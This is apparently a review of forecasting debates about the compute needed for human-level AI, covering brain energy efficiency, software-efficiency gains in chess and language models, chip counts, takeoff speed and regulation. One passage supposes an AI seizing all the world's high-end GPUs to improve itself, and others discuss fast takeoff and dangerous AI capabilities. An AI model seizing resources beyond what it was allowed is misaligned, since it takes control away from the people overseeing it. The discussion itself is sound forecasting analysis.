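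He applies similar reasoning to wiring. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that every tile uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to pass on a bit. The brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring, carrying about 10 bits per second:

10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt.

Cannell estimates that the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, the brain uses within about a factor of ten of the minimum power.

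From this he infers that AI will not far surpass people soon after matching them. If the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, hardware could still improve by a factor of a million after AI reached human level. That improvement might normally take two decades, but AI researchers working at high speed could achieve it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, most of that improvement isn't available. Cannell used this argument against Yudkowsky, who had written that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than physics allows.

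The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A computer can use plenty of energy to store a bit reliably, then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It also doesn't have to multiply numbers the way a synapse does. Cannell's method implies about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication, but DaemonicSigil calculates that the physical minimum is below 0.32. Information can also travel any distance without using energy, for example on a hard drive drifting through space.

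Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit they erase. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical, and he said almost nobody was working on them. He agreed that he should have stated this restriction more carefully. With the restriction, his claim depends on what engineers will manage to build, which is much harder to predict than what the laws of physics allow.

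Critics also disputed his account of ordinary wires. Byrnes argued that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same time, so the wire is not a row of tiles copying a bit from one to the next. Cannell helped fund a contest for the best technical arguments about his claims, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) names DaemonicSigil and Byrnes among the four winners.

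In another entry, the calculated heat loss in 100 metres of thick coaxial cable was less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum for each bit and millimetre. The cable is too thick to fit inside a chip, so this doesn't show that chips can do as well, but it does show that his minimum is not a law of physics. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, said the tile model was probably invalid.

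### Does an efficient brain mean a slow takeoff?

Even if Cannell is right about the energy limit, it would do little to slow the first human-level AIs, because electricity is cheap. Byrnes imagines an AI that uses a thousand times as much power as a 20-watt brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. Cannell estimates that each copy would need 1 kilowatt or less, or about 10 cents an hour, and he says the world could run billions of copies without dramatically increasing its power production. Commenters added that an AI could use a computer the size of a factory, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull, much as a jet burns more fuel than a bird but flies faster.

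Cannell's better argument for a slow takeoff is about the supply of chips. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations per day. He put the training of a human-level AI at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations and assumed that each further step in ability would take ten times more. An AI that seized all of those GPUs could not complete even one step in a week at the upper figure, but might complete three at the lower one.

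This argument depends on how much computation training takes. Byrnes's guess of about 2×10²² operations is one-fiftieth of Cannell's lower figure, and a million GPUs could in principle perform that many operations in 20 seconds. Cannell lists evidence for the lower end of his range as one of the signs that a fast takeoff is more likely.

A brain can also use very little energy per operation and still perform far more operations than the task requires. An AI that rewrites its own program can benefit from a better algorithm without better chips. Cannell excluded people's problem-solving methods from *Brain Efficiency*, but he did argue that the brain's circuits are efficient. People can recognise what is in a picture within a second, in a dozen to a hundred steps, and he thinks few programs could do it in fewer. However, each step uses an enormous number of neurons at once. Yudkowsky expects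 that a program could do less total work by taking many more steps in sequence, which chips are fast enough to do but neurons are not. Cannell replies that a chip working through one step at a time would leave most of its transistors idle.

He also thinks a much better algorithm would be hard to find. Evolution arrived at similar brains in several distant branches of the animal kingdom, and AI researchers then arrived at neural networks too. This is some evidence that neural networks are a good general approach, but it doesn't show how efficient the best one could be. Cannell says he has found possible improvements worth perhaps a few factors of ten, and he expects AI to need much of that gain just to reach a powerful human level.

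## Measured software gains and the size of the overhang

Chess has one of the longest records of how quickly programmers can make an AI more efficient, which estimates based on the brain don't show. The record is long because a chess program's strength is easy to measure and many old programs still run.

### Chess programs on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play as well as Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue had 480 chips built only for chess. hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, and slowed it by limiting the number of positions it could examine. After 10,000 simulated games, hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 PC.

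hippke had guessed the speed of old PCs from general ratings. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke used measurements of Stockfish itself running on them, and the answer moved to a 1997 PC. The PC programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

Better software helped less on the slowest machines. Stockfish's rating fell by 14 points the first time hippke halved the computation and by 335 points the last time.

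In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano proposed answering that question by comparing old and new chess programs on both old and new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke found that the 1990s program Rebel 6, given as much time as programs get on modern computers, had to examine 800 times as many positions as Stockfish 13 to play equally well.

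The gain was smaller at the level of play that 1990s computers could reach. A later estimate based on hippke's graphs was that modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute used by the winner, Fritz. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. The two software figures, 50 and 800, come from different programs, so scale may not explain the whole difference between them, but the smaller one is the better guide to what software can do on a weak machine.

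Chess shows that a decade or two of programming can bring champion-level play to a home computer. But a chess program needs almost no knowledge of the world, so it avoids the memory problem that a human-level AI would face. Slow machines weakened Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, more than they weakened Stockfish 8, and hippke noted that some old computers might not be able to run Leela's network.

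Commenters also told Christiano that chess was unusual because its programs had improved through many small tricks. Other problems have seen sudden jumps. In Go, a neural network that barely searches ahead plays better on a single processor core than older programs do on large clusters. The factor of 50 is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for AI in general.

### How fast language models become more efficient

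Researchers usually measure software gains in language models by how much less training compute a new model needs to match an old one. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* starts from three published rates that seem to agree. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about four times a year. The third estimate is that the cost of running a model falls by a factor of three each year, and running a model matters most for the minimum hardware.

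An analysis from late 2025 estimated a much faster rate for matching an ability that another model already has. For each of several scores on a set of tests, it tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because developers can train a new model on an older one's output.

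A critic objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result by making later models look efficient. The critic withdrew this claim because removing the two models lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic's other concern, that the rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, remains unresolved. Newer models also often do more computation before they answer, which offsets some of the savings in training. In one pair of models from the same company, the newer one was trained with a tenth of the compute but cost more to use.

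A review by Epoch AI found estimates of yearly software gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

Byrnes doubts that better learning algorithms explain much of this. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. He credits all later changes to the core algorithm with less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He sorts the rest of the progress into four groups:

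- methods for handling long texts, which he thinks are important but can't put a number on;
- engineering for particular chips, which has a ceiling because a chip can't be more than 100% busy;
- better training data;
- new abilities, such as handling images, that aren't really gains in efficiency.

Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because they are harder to coordinate, they do useful work only 40% of the time instead of 60%. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company might call this a 1.5-fold software gain, although its chips are no busier than before the purchase. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, and he raised his estimate for the core algorithm after readers pointed out improvements he had missed.

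He checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year.

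Byrnes thinks the cost of running a model has fallen mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. When the largest models improve, the small ones improve too. If he is right, this route to human-level AI on a small machine requires someone to build a large model first.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of Epoch AI's rate, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 at this small scale. Adding published estimates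 for other improvements brought the total factor to about 76.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They calculated that the advantage would grow to 352-fold at 1.3×10²² operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023.

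Another gain that depends on scale came in 2022, when researchers realised that they had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this was worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget, and everything else added only 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by modern standards, the software gain might be only 20-fold. At the traditional pace, hardware improves about 32-fold in a decade.

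These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. Researchers have also spent much less effort making large LSTMs work well, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

If the finding holds, the yearly rates are a poor guide to gains on small machines. Much of the threefold yearly gain came from growing computing budgets, which made the one-time switch to the Transformer more valuable every year. A developer whose budget stayed small would have gained far less. A threefold yearly gain compounds to about 59,000-fold over ten years, but this does not show that a task for a data centre will soon fit on one card.

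This limits training on a small machine more than running a finished model there, since a developer can train a large model first and then distil it. It also doesn't rule out Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm, which might work well at a small scale.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

Models that already run on a single gaming card provide more direct evidence. Epoch AI compared them with the best models of any size up to August 2025 and found that an RTX 5090, a card costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier.

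In June 2023, GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. Seven months later, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 74%, more than double GPT-4's score with less than a fiftieth of its estimated parameters.

The lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. A later comparison by Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best private ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but it included models far too large to run on a gaming card.

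In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own real tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees (*Our latest work*). If a language model reaches human level and the pattern continues, a gaming card might match it about a year later. That would fit Byrnes's forecast for running an AI, but it depends on how much more ability developers can fit into the card's memory.

### How many copies could run at once

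Cannell estimated that the chips Nvidia made in 2021 could together do 5×10²¹ FLOP/s.

The world's capacity is now about ten times that. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's supply of AI computing. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9×10¹⁵ operations per second at very low precision for the B200, the GPU inside the GB200. At the higher precision common in training, the B200 does about a quarter of that. If the GB300 is about as fast, the world had roughly 2×10²² FLOP/s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 5×10²² FLOP/s by the end of 2026.

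| Needed for one copy | Nvidia's 2021 output | The world's AI chips, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes's upper figure) | 50 million copies | 500 million copies |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 5 million copies | 50 million copies |
| 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s (the Metaculus forecast) | 17,000 copies | 170,000 copies |

These counts assume that every chip runs the AI at full speed, although most chips are already in use for other work. The figure of 500 million is consistent with *Foom & Doom 1*, in which Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

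Limited memory could greatly reduce the number of copies. The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and the older H100 has 80, or about 80 gigabytes for every 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on both chips. At that ratio, the world's AI chips have about 4 million terabytes. That would hold 400 million copies at Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes each, 40 million at his later limit of 100 gigabytes, or only 32,000 at Cannell's original 125 terabytes.

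Copies can avoid most of this limit by sharing networks. If about 1,500 copies shared each of the 32,000 networks, the total would return to about 50 million, provided each copy needed little memory of its own. But copies that learn different things from their work, as Byrnes expects, would each have to store what they learned.

Memory and the links between chips may be becoming less of a limit on running AI agents. Epoch AI has begun to measure the capacity for running agents with an index that includes both. On this index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone.

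### Timing and takeoff

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that it might be safer to build human-level AI sooner, while fewer chips were available to run it. The AI's influence would then grow more slowly, and governments would have fewer chip owners to coordinate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that it is too late for this because the overhang is already vast.

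His reply is convincing if one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The chips Nvidia made in 2021 could then have run 50 million copies, and 50 million artificial von Neumanns would change the world very quickly even without another 450 million. His reply is weaker if a copy needs 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because those chips could then have run only 17,000 copies, and the chips added since might make a real difference. Altman's argument therefore works best if human-level AI needs a lot of hardware.

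Byrnes expects a fast takeoff in any case. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that the new kind of AI he envisions will go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people in two years at most. He thinks the progress from first looking impressive to that level might take no more than 30 person-years of research. He sees some support in the history of language models, where he believes researchers quickly found most of the efficiency available from the Transformer. They might improve a new design just as quickly, though he says the comparison isn't strong evidence.

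Other people expect a fast takeoff because they think AI will take over AI research and keep improving its own software. If the best improvements help only in larger training runs, the AI systems doing this research would soon need more chips. Epoch AI calls this argument suggestive in its review but notes that these systems might find ways around the problem. Unlike Cannell's energy-limit argument, this argument for a slower takeoff would hold even if much better chips were possible.

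### Regulation

Byrnes doubts that governments could control human-level AI by monitoring large data centres. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train one. He also thinks the research leading up to it will consist mostly of small experiments that people publish openly, which would be very hard to regulate. He cites figures that put sales of the RTX 4090 at 130,000 by early 2023, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs.

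If Cannell's estimate is right, a regulator's job would be easier but still difficult. A thousand H100s are only about one fifty-thousandth of the world's AI computing capacity, so watching only the few largest data centres would miss most places where a human-level AI could run.

Byrnes argues that an AI able to design a deadly pandemic is dangerous even if other AIs are far more capable. He is answering the objection that if a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, data centres will always run better ones, and their owners could protect everyone else. The owners might not try to prevent the harm, or might fail, and he points out that governments haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, despite their power and expertise. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that the owners might also have only 6 to 12 months to prepare before a similar AI ran on a gaming card.

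Another reply is that the first human-level AI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the largest clusters, and that by the time anyone gets it to run on less hardware, people will have trustworthy AI to advise them. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university could just as well find the new algorithm first, because researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. He adds that expecting to have AI advisers is no reason to put off thinking about what comes next.

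Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a small group would come first. If an algorithm's advantage appears only at scale, a university might test it on a small cluster, see little improvement, and abandon it. An algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, which needs very little compute to reach human level, would not have this problem.
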